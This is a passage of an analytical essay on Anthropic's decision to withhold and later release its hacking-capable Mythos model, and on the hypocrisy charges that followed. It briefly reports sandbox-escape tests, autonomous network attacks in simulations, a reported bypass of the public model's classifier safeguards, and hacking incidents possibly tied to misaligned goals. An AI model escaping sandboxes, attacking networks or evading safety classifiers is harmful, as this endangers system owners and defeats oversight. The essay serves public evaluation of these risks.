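The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic reported similar limits in its system card. Outside testers had found that an early version could not discover any new way out of a properly configured sandbox (a sealed test environment) with up-to-date software.

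AISI independently confirmed that the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. But AISI did not measure how much damage a public release would have done, which depends on how many real networks resemble the simulated one. A small hospital's network, with old software and no one monitoring it, may resemble the simulation more closely than a large bank's does.

How big the improvement looked also depended on the test. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport noted that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a well-known benchmark, against 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, and called this solid incremental progress. One could equally say that the model failed about half as often. More importantly, CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description. It hardly tests the discovery of new flaws or the building of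 attacks, on which Anthropic had based its warning.

### The evidence that was missing

Ten days after the announcement, the computer security specialists Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in an essay, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They still thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and took its decision to hold back as a sign of seriousness.

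Schneier and Lie most wanted to know how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating for 89 per cent of the 198 findings they reviewed. Schneier and Lie found this impressive but incomplete, because it did not cover the model's unfiltered output. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent flaws in sound code. If Mythos Preview did the same, skilled people would still have to sort through its output, and the successes Anthropic presented might not be typical.

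Anthropic's own testing supports this worry. Schneier and Lie cited Mythos Preview's 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with two for Anthropic's earlier flagship. In a formal version of the test described in Anthropic's system card, almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, both already fixed. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences. Mythos Preview still did better than older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws, so the improvement was real, but the number of working attacks doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the model exploited.

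Schneier and Lie also asked about unfamiliar software. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux operating system, and the makers of that software were the ones with access to Mythos Preview. The model is less familiar with medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems, and might find few vulnerabilities in them unaided. But an attacker who knew such a system well could provide the expertise the model lacked. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted access for academics and specialists in these fields, along with independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. They objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, though they did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

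Meeting these requests would have improved the decision whatever Anthropic's motives were. The lower the rate of false alarms, the stronger the case would have been for treating Mythos Preview as something new. But as with GPT-2, wider access would have increased the risk of misuse and leaks.

### Finding the same flaws with cheap models

Other critics argued that the model was not so special. Aisle, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, took examples from Anthropic's announcement and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models that anyone could use. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading example. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens.

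People who repeated this result often left out how much help the models had. Aisle had isolated the faulty function and explained what it did and which part of the input came from the network, whereas Mythos Preview had started with a whole codebase. Fort stated plainly that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw from beginning to end. He argued that a well-designed system can narrow down the code, so the expertise built into the system matters more than the model. Aisle sells such expertise, which is a reason to read the argument with care, though it also published the full transcripts.

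The small models did much worse on harder material. Only one of the eight recovered the full reasoning behind the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and one called the faulty code robust. At a reader's suggestion, Aisle also tested whether models could tell that the FreeBSD function had been fixed. Six models checked the repaired code three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Schneier and Lie had asked about this kind of error.

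False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A volunteer who maintains a program has to read every report, while an attacker can test each suggested flaw on a private copy and needs only one that works. So cheap models that raise many false alarms could be nearly useless to the volunteer but still worth an attacker's time.

Others came closer to the conditions of a real search. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos reproduced findings like Mythos Preview's using commercially available Claude models and a "harness", software that gives a model tools and memory and organises its work. The Decoder compared Aisle's report with another replication and noted that neither ruled out an advantage for Mythos Preview in building working attacks. Mythos Preview had fitted a long attack into a small space by splitting it over 15 separate requests. None of the small models in Aisle's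 experiment proposed this, although several proposed other approaches that Aisle did not test.

The replications help in estimating marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. If public models can find most of the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview protected less than Anthropic implied. The flaws could still do harm, and because attackers could already find many of them, there would be reason to repair software quickly.

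### What later checks showed

Anthropic published partial figures on false alarms in the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 suspected flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and that 62.4 per cent deserved the high or critical rating.

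About one in ten of the serious-looking reports was therefore a false alarm. This is much better than the small models did on the repaired FreeBSD code, although the two tests are too different to compare exactly. The model also exaggerated the severity of more than a quarter of its findings. In April, Anthropic had reported 89 per cent agreement from 198 reviews, a figure that Schneier and Lie rightly called incomplete. The newer result is less favourable, although the two measures are not identical.

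The claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws held up reasonably well. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software, and if the rest of the list proved equally accurate, the total would be nearly 3,900. Anthropic's partners reported more than ten thousand others in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic published most of these figures, but Mozilla and the security firms did their own checking, and their staff would have noticed if the flaws were not real.

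AISI's caution about the industrial network also proved sensible. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model, which the institute tested in May, took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Much less is known about the harm Anthropic said it was preventing, because nobody can observe what would have happened if attackers had received the model in April. By May 22 the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. The backlog supports Anthropic's argument that defenders needed a head start, but it also means that most of these flaws were still unfixed after six weeks of withholding the model.

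### The release in June

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations. A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that less than three months before this release, the company had found no existing safeguards sufficient.

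Marcus took this as proof that the warning had been a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote "Scare, hype, release" and pointed out that several of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic. By his account, the company had frightened the public, watched its valuation rise, "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale.

Anthropic's defence depends on those guardrails. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two forms of the new model that share the same weights. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, while the public got Fable 5, which has classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity and other risky subjects. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well on hacking tasks as a model that was already public.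 Anthropic judged these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

On this description, the public did not receive the ability that Anthropic had withheld in April. The company had also said then that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. The release is consistent with that statement, and Marcus was wrong to treat the release alone as proof that the warning was empty.

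The timing is harder to explain. On May 22 Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Fable 5 came out 18 days later. Work on the safeguards may have been nearly complete in May, since the company was already running some protections against hacking on its public models, or the company may have lowered its standard. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not tell which. It would have helped them to know what the safeguards could do in June that they could not do in May.

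On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both new models, and the company cut off access for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reported that Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the government lifted the controls after talks with Anthropic, and that the company had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by July 1.

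A serious bypass would weaken both Anthropic's defence of the release, because the public model has the full ability underneath, and Marcus's view that there was little to fear. The order does not prove either point, since officials may have relied partly on what Anthropic had told them about its models. In October, Anthropic still required security professionals to apply for access to the strongest hacking abilities, now in three tiers. If it had invented the danger in April, it would have had less reason to keep the restriction for six months, though it can also sell exclusive access.

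### How far an announcement should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the quarrel about motives more exact. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate anything about Mythos Preview. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a firm's new model is dangerous, and that the firm would withhold a dangerous model with probability 0.8. The firm might also withhold a harmless model, for publicity or to save processors, with a probability that we can call *q*. Once the firm announces that it is withholding the model, the outsider's belief that it is dangerous should become:

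(0.30 × 0.8) ÷ (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × *q*)

The outsider then learns that an independent test of the model came back positive. Dangerous models are 4.5 times as likely as harmless ones to test positive (for instance, 90 per cent compared with 20 per cent).

| Chance that the firm would withhold a harmless model (*q*) | Belief after the announcement | Belief after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
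| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The announcement more than doubles the initial estimate of 0.30 for an outsider who trusts the firm. An outsider who thinks the firm would withhold a harmless model as readily as a dangerous one stays at 0.30. Critics who show that the firm wants publicity are arguing for a higher *q*. If they succeed, the announcement loses its value as evidence, but this does not show that the model is safe. The estimate would fall below 0.30 only if the firm were more likely to withhold a harmless model than a dangerous one, and wanting publicity does not by itself imply that.

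The value of *q* can also change with experience. If firms learn from the June order that governments may act on their warnings and shut down their products, a false warning becomes a riskier way to advertise, and later warnings are somewhat more credible.

Test results change people's estimates more than arguments about character do. After one positive result, the outsider who gave the announcement no weight reaches 0.66, slightly above where the trusting outsider stood before the test. A second independent test of the same quality would bring the two to 0.90 and 0.97, so they would nearly agree about the model while still disagreeing about the firm. A negative result would be just as useful, because it would lower the estimate of the outsider at 0.36 to 0.07, and a firm that had exaggerated could not explain it away.

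All this depends on harmless models rarely testing positive. If 60 per cent of them would, a positive result is only 1.5 times more likely for a dangerous model, and it raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 0.36 to only 0.46. A test on a simulated network without defenders has this weakness when it is used to judge whether a model could overcome well-protected systems. AISI said in April that its future tests would include active monitoring and staff or software responding to attacks as they happen. Tests like these were more useful, both to people who doubted Anthropic's warning and to people who believed it, than further argument about why the company gave it.

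## Accusations of hypocrisy and how developers respond

Outsiders who cannot test a model can still compare its developer's statements with its developer's conduct. In the autumn of 2026 many people did this with Anthropic, which had long presented itself as the most responsible AI company. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement whose signatories complained that Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision.

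### Three accusations under one name

People who call a developer hypocritical may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that its conduct contradicts a principle it has stated, that it never sincerely held the principle, or that it dropped the principle when keeping it became a disadvantage.

To show that a developer has contradicted itself, a critic needs a statement of the principle in the developer's own words, made before the conduct in question, and must show that the statement and the conduct conflict on a fair reading. The developer's motives are irrelevant to whether there is a contradiction. Developers usually respond that the principle was narrower than people remember.

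Insincerity is much harder to prove, because it depends on what people inside the company believed at the time. Internal messages, staff testimony or a habit of ignoring the principle in private could establish it. Public lapses are weak evidence, since people also break principles they hold. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, made this kind of accusation in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, saying Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She argued that its safety policy had focused from the start on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already do. That may be a serious fault, but it is not evidence of insincerity, because people can sincerely worry about the wrong risks.

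A critic who accuses a developer of dropping a principle because it was burdensome has to show that the burden grew before the change, and that the developer had learned nothing else that would justify the change. Companies do change their minds for good reasons. One sign of an honest revision is that the company sometimes also revises its rules against its own interest.

### Why a hypocrite can still be right

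In August 2025 OpenAI published model weights and wrote that it could not revoke access to them once they were published. A critic who called this hypocritical would not have shown that anyone can recall published weights. Rejecting a claim because the speaker does not act on it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Whether a model can take over a company's network depends on the model, not on its developer's character.

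Conduct can still be evidence when the speaker knows more than the audience. If a company calls a model too dangerous for the public but lets its own staff run it with few precautions, outsiders may reasonably infer that the people who know the model best are not very afraid of it. Competition weakens this inference. A developer may believe that all companies should slow down but that slowing down alone would achieve little, just as a citizen can vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying more. Amodei (2026) takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and he could keep building models in the meantime without contradicting himself.

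A developer's hypocrisy does more to discredit its stated reasons when outsiders cannot check them. Mozilla's engineers could check whether the flaws that Mythos Preview reported in Firefox were real, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether its safeguards had been inadequate in April and adequate in June. Someone who has caught the company breaking its word therefore has reason to rely less on its account of the safeguards, but no reason to doubt the Firefox flaws.

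Philosophers also disagree about whether hypocrites may blame other people, even when the blame is accurate. In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), R. Jay Wallace argued that anyone who blames others takes on a commitment to examine their own conduct. He thought hypocrites shirk this commitment, and so treat their own interest in escaping criticism as more important than other people's. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller similarly argued in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) that people who are disposed to blame others but not themselves for the same fault reject the moral equality of persons, on which the right to blame rests, and so forfeit that right. In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), Patrick Todd argued that the right to blame depends on whether the person blaming is really committed to the value at stake. On his view,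 a company that lapsed but still cared about the value could go on criticising its rivals, but a company that had only pretended to care never had the right to do so.

Macalester Bell argued in *The Standing to Blame* (2013) that people should not get to dismiss criticism because the critic is a hypocrite, since the criticism can still be correct and give them a reason to improve. For people who want to know whether a release is safe, this seems the most important point in the debate. When Anthropic warns that companies lose control of open weights, a rival might reply that Anthropic is in no position to lecture anyone. Even if that is true, the rival still has to say what it would do about a dangerous model that anyone can download.

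### The promise to pause

The best-documented complaint against Anthropic concerns its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of model capability would require. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also say the old policy contained a commitment to pause.

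On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which omitted the commitment (Anthropic, 2026). According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

With this explanation, Anthropic comes close to admitting that it dropped the promise because pausing would put it at a disadvantage to competitors. But that disadvantage could have two bad effects. Anthropic would lose revenue, and less careful companies might take the lead, in which case the pause might not make anyone safer. A company that cared only about safety might abandon the promise for the second reason. However, this defence was already available in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors and could foresee that they might not stop. The lack of regulation is more plausibly a new reason, because in 2023 a company could reasonably hope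 that governments would soon impose similar rules on everyone. The comparison with the taxpayer does not help Anthropic here, because the company had promised to pause whether or not anyone else did.

Some people doubt that it was a promise at all. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter answered that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms on more than a dozen occasions, and had invited the commenter to hold the company to it. One person's memory of private conversations cannot settle what a company promised. If the memory is accurate, though, it counts against the theory that the policy was only ever marketing, because the employees seem to have believed in it. (They were also defending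 their employer to a critic at the time.)

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had scaled back its commitments under competitive pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the report was oversimplified but not wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he added that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed the company had broken its word, and that some now put no value on any laboratory's safety commitments.

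Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview six weeks after publishing version 3.0 of its policy, so it was still willing to hold back a model even though it no longer promised to. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists four more versions up to July 8, with marked-up copies showing the changes. These copies make it hard to accuse the company of hiding its revisions, but the policy offers limited assurance because Anthropic can rewrite it every few weeks.

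Anthropic did add targets with dates. In February, for example, it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on October 6. Critics can hold Anthropic to a target like this, although the company could meet it without ever giving up a release.

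### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the text. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language, and that some ideas, such as Amodei's on slowing the pace of development, were still too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was a bad sign even as a compromise offer, because it showed what Anthropic would accept.

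Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was not satisfied either. On October 19 he wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He listed nine things the company had done in the past year that seemed to conflict with its image. Amodei answered two days later in a long post on X. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and summarises the replies.

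| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, from before he called for a slower pace |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | The same |
| Massive use of computing power inside the company to speed up AI research | The same |
| Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, without the commitment to slow or stop alone | Necessary for flexibility |
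| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside that policy, with no binding rules on internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking incidents involving Claude on a misconfiguration and not on misaligned goals | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place", after a White House accord on superintelligence | Anthropic could have handled it better |
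| The draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled it better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three but seems to have thought that a company making difficult decisions should expect some errors. He welcomed the criticism in general and wrote that something would be wrong if people did not harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size almost every day.

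The list mixes different accusations. The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy fits the complaint about dropping a principle when it became burdensome. The chips and the computing deals are at most contradictions, and only if Anthropic's principles ruled out racing ahead. Nothing on the list shows directly that the company's leaders never believed what they said. The letter to Congress comes closest, because it gave legislators an account that suited Anthropic and that the company later backed away from. But a hasty or defensive employee could have written it in good faith.

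Amodei's point about dates addresses only the complaint that Anthropic sped up after asking everyone to slow down. The company had been warning about AI for much longer. Nolan reported that the founders, who started Anthropic in 2021, had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough.

Amodei then offered nine decisions of his own, all from the same year, which he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

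- supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular, and arguing for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed
- putting very strict biological safeguards on its models
- holding back its Mythos-class models
- publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- the company's clash with the US Department of War
- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
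- publishing extensive reports on its models and their risks
- contributing 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund

The Mythos delay bears most directly on release decisions. According to Constantin, Amodei said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June, when stronger safeguards were in place. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. Ordinary testing would have filled some of those four months anyway. Only the extra time is evidence of restraint, and outsiders cannot easily tell how long that was. The claim about the lead is plausible, however. By October, Anthropic was describing a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly equal to Mythos at exploiting software flaws, and when competitors catch up that quickly, even a short delay uses up much of a lead.

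### Whether every decision can look like a scheme

Amodei remarked, correctly, that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision on his list. Someone could describe export controls as a way to hold back Chinese competitors, the fund as good publicity before a share sale, and the Mythos delay as an advertisement. Had Anthropic released Mythos in February, the same person could have called it reckless and greedy, so outsiders can't learn anything about the company from a suspicion that would fit whatever it did.

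But the argument also weakens Amodei's defence. If self-interest can explain all nine decisions, they cannot prove that the motive was safety. His own "race to the top" strategy can be made to fit about as many decisions as the suspicions can. Anthropic is supposed to show that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed, so that others have to copy it. In his November essay, he says that companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when job candidates who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. He also says that the strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead. On that theory, almost anything that keeps the company ahead is good for safety, including custom chips, $500 billion of computing and faster research. Amodei admits to "a real tension", because a company in the lead also speeds up everyone else. But unless he says how much acceleration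 would be too much, outsiders cannot tell when the strategy has failed.

Mowshowitz was pleased that Amodei had answered Calvin directly and at length. He agreed that the nine decisions had involved sacrifices and thought none of them was a nefarious scheme. He also thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, had left Anthropic little choice. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence of sincerity than the sacrifices suggest, because a company in that position would have made them whatever it believed. More broadly, he argued that a company can be the best of those available and still fall short of what the situation demands. An observer's opinion of Anthropic then depends mostly on how hard they think the safety problem is, and a record of the company's good and bad acts can't settle that question.

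Lists like these can settle particular contradictions, such as whether Anthropic had promised to pause or whether a letter to Congress was accurate. They are much worse at settling whether the company is sincere, because each author chooses the entries and there is no common scale for weighing a computing deal against a postponed release. A sincere company following Amodei's strategy and an ordinary company with a safety brand would also each do most of the things on both lists, such as signing large computing contracts and publishing long reports.

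The useful entries are those on which the two kinds of company would probably differ. The biological safeguards look like the strongest entry on Amodei's side. He said that they are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. A company interested only in its image would want safeguards that sounded strict but annoyed few paying customers. The strongest entry on Calvin's side is that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which was meant to bind the company when safety and commercial interest conflicted.

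CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for research into making AI safe. On that reading, the computing deals and the caution are parts of the same plan. CA23 objects on practical grounds that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month. That kind of complaint is easier to test than a charge of hypocrisy, because outsiders can compare the dates on which companies reach similar results.

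### Soares and the company's stated beliefs

On November 19, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose former colleague had persuaded Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2, posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He started from what the leaders of AI companies say they believe and asked how people with those beliefs should behave.

These leaders, Soares wrote, regularly acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building such machines by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares said he was not confident what the right course would be in those circumstances, but he was confident that anyone who takes on the job also takes on a greater duty to do everything in their power to "*change the circumstances*". He thought Anthropic had not done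 this and that its public statements made matters worse. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in an interview in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to what Coxon had meant by resigning. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

This is an accusation of contradiction, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. It is stronger if Amodei is sincere, because the duty follows from what he believes. The argument also holds if other companies would carry on regardless, because someone who cannot stop a race alone can still testify plainly about the danger and press for laws that would stop everyone. The leaked bill was awkward for Anthropic because the company had been able to ask Congress for what it wanted, and it had circulated a text that many safety advocates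 thought too weak.

Amodei's best reply is that Soares has misdescribed his beliefs. In his November essay, Amodei denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He holds that developers' choices can make the risks very small, and that a general halt is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Someone with those beliefs would want rules and careful engineering but would not feel obliged to do everything possible to stop the race. But then Amodei ought to be able to answer the question about killing all humans directly, including how large he thinks the risk is now. Hardly anyone does "everything in their power" for any cause, so falling short of that standard is a milder fault than "hypocrisy" suggests.

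Eleven days after Soares published his article, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei's essay also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, limit the speed of AI that improves itself, and pace the most advanced AI development. These proposals are at least attempts to change the circumstances.

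The criticism may have contributed to the pause, but the order of events does not prove it. Amodei had called for a slower pace earlier in the autumn, and he may have had test results that the critics did not know about. An outsider who thought Anthropic released models out of greed could now suspect the same motive for withholding them, since its staff might go on using tools that customers and competitors cannot have. A charge of hypocrisy can push a developer toward releasing or withholding models, depending on the principle it professes. Anthropic professes caution, so critics hold its releases against it, while OpenAI's name implies openness, so it invites the same charge whenever it withholds its weights.

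### Silence or greater honesty

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers and colleagues proposed that hypocrites anger people by sending a false signal. Someone who condemns a fault implies that they do not commit it, so others feel deceived when that person turns out to be guilty of it.

Jordan and colleagues tested this in five studies, using short stories about invented people. In the first, 619 participants read about situations such as a student cheating in an exam or an athlete taking drugs. They trusted and liked a character more if the character condemned the behaviour, but only when they had no information about the character's own conduct. In the second study, condemning a fault improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to commit it. In the third, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who directly lied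 about their own conduct.

The last two studies are the most useful for a company accused of hypocrisy. Participants did not hold hypocrisy against characters who condemned a fault while admitting they committed it themselves. These characters still acted against their principles, but they had not misled anyone. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help.

This would explain why former allies, who had relied on the signal, are among Anthropic's angriest critics. It also suggests that Amodei's concessions could achieve only so much. He admitted mistakes over the letter, the remark and the bill, but he defended the change to the scaling policy, so people who felt deceived about the promise to pause got no admission about it. However, the experiments measured how strangers judged fictional individuals. Readers may be less forgiving of a confession from a public relations department than of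 one from a friend, and they may forgive a company without finding its reasons convincing.

Research on companies points to two opposite ways of responding to the threat of accusations of hypocrisy. One is to say less. *Strategic Silence* (2018), by W. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis, studied companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of firms with high ratings for environmental and social conduct. It found that companies were more likely to keep quiet about their membership when other information about their environmental record could have made them look hypocritical. These companies withheld a true and favourable fact because they feared the reaction to it.

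The other response is to disclose more honestly. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou analysed data from 2004 to 2007 on 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, to find which ones appeared open while leaving out the worst of their environmental damage. They measured selective disclosure as the share of environmental indicators a company reported minus the share of its total damage that those indicators covered. A company that reported eight of ten indicators, but only the ones responsible for 30 per cent of its damage, would score 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

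Marquis and colleagues found that companies that did more damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. The study was observational, so those countries may also have differed in ways the analysis did not capture. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that scrutiny simply makes companies hide things.

The two findings are compatible because the companies were deciding about different things. Membership of an index is favourable extra information that a company can leave out with little harm to itself. Pollution exists whether or not the company reports it, and if outsiders can estimate the total, a partial report may look worse than a full one. Companies are therefore more likely to be honest when someone else could discover what they left out.

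An AI developer that sees how critics treated Anthropic over its promise to pause may decide never to make one. Mowshowitz described observers asking why anyone else should commit if Anthropic could not. Developers can also remove a contradiction by weakening the principle to match their conduct. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had that effect, whether or not Anthropic intended it. A successful accusation of hypocrisy may therefore leave the public with fewer promises to enforce.

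Scrutiny gives developers a reason to be accurate about results that outside testers can reproduce. A developer that exaggerates or conceals a released model's hacking ability risks contradiction by a government institute or a security firm. If it withholds a model, it may be able to avoid the subject by never mentioning that the model exists. Critics who treat every announced restriction as hypocrisy could therefore lead developers to announce fewer restrictions without releasing any more models.

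These predictions rest on an analogy, and the numerical results behind them can't be applied directly to AI developers. Marquis and colleagues could compare the environmental damage of thousands of companies on a common scale, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and there is no agreed measure of the harm a release might do. Those thousands of companies were also deciding what to report about operations already under way, while an AI developer may still be deciding whether to release a model. It can therefore respond to the threat of a hypocrisy charge by changing that decision as well as what it reports.

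## Moral language and public campaigns for or against a release

Critics who accuse a developer of hypocrisy hold it to principles it has professed. Campaigners often go further and hold developers to duties they never accepted, either to share a model with everyone or to keep it from everyone. Both demands were made in July 2026. Twenty-five companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24, a letter urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) describes a second letter, published four days later, in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop the means to deliberately slow work on the most advanced AI.

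### The duty to share

The July 24 letter defends open weights on grounds of fairness. It argues that they let a university or a small firm build on an advanced model without training its own or paying the highest prices for every task, and that competition spreads the gains instead of leaving them "concentrated in a few hands".

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, appealed to the long-standing scientific norm of openness. It argued that private laboratories already have reasons to keep data and code to themselves, that a culture of openness gives them a social incentive to publish anyway, and that when a respected laboratory withholds its work, others can more easily do the same. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it.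 It argued that no vendor can fix the public's susceptibility to convincing fake news, so the public needs to know about the danger. EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have published the full model, but it asked for access for academics and for wider consultation before anyone withheld a model again.

The third argument is that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that openness spreads control, helps outsiders evaluate models and speeds up progress. But they expect some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and propose other ways to get the same benefits, such as special access for auditors and democratic oversight of developers. These alternatives are weaker in one respect, because the developer can change an auditor's terms of access.

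Both sides dispute the comparison with open-source software, which the letter cites as proof that transparency can be safer than secrecy. Seger and colleagues argue that flaws in AI models take longer to study and are harder to fix, and that attackers will keep the unfixed version. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) adds that a programmer can read source code but not billions of learned numbers. On this view, the real benefit of openness is that more people can test a model. That is valuable, but a developer can allow a good deal of testing without publishing the weights.

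### The duty to strangers

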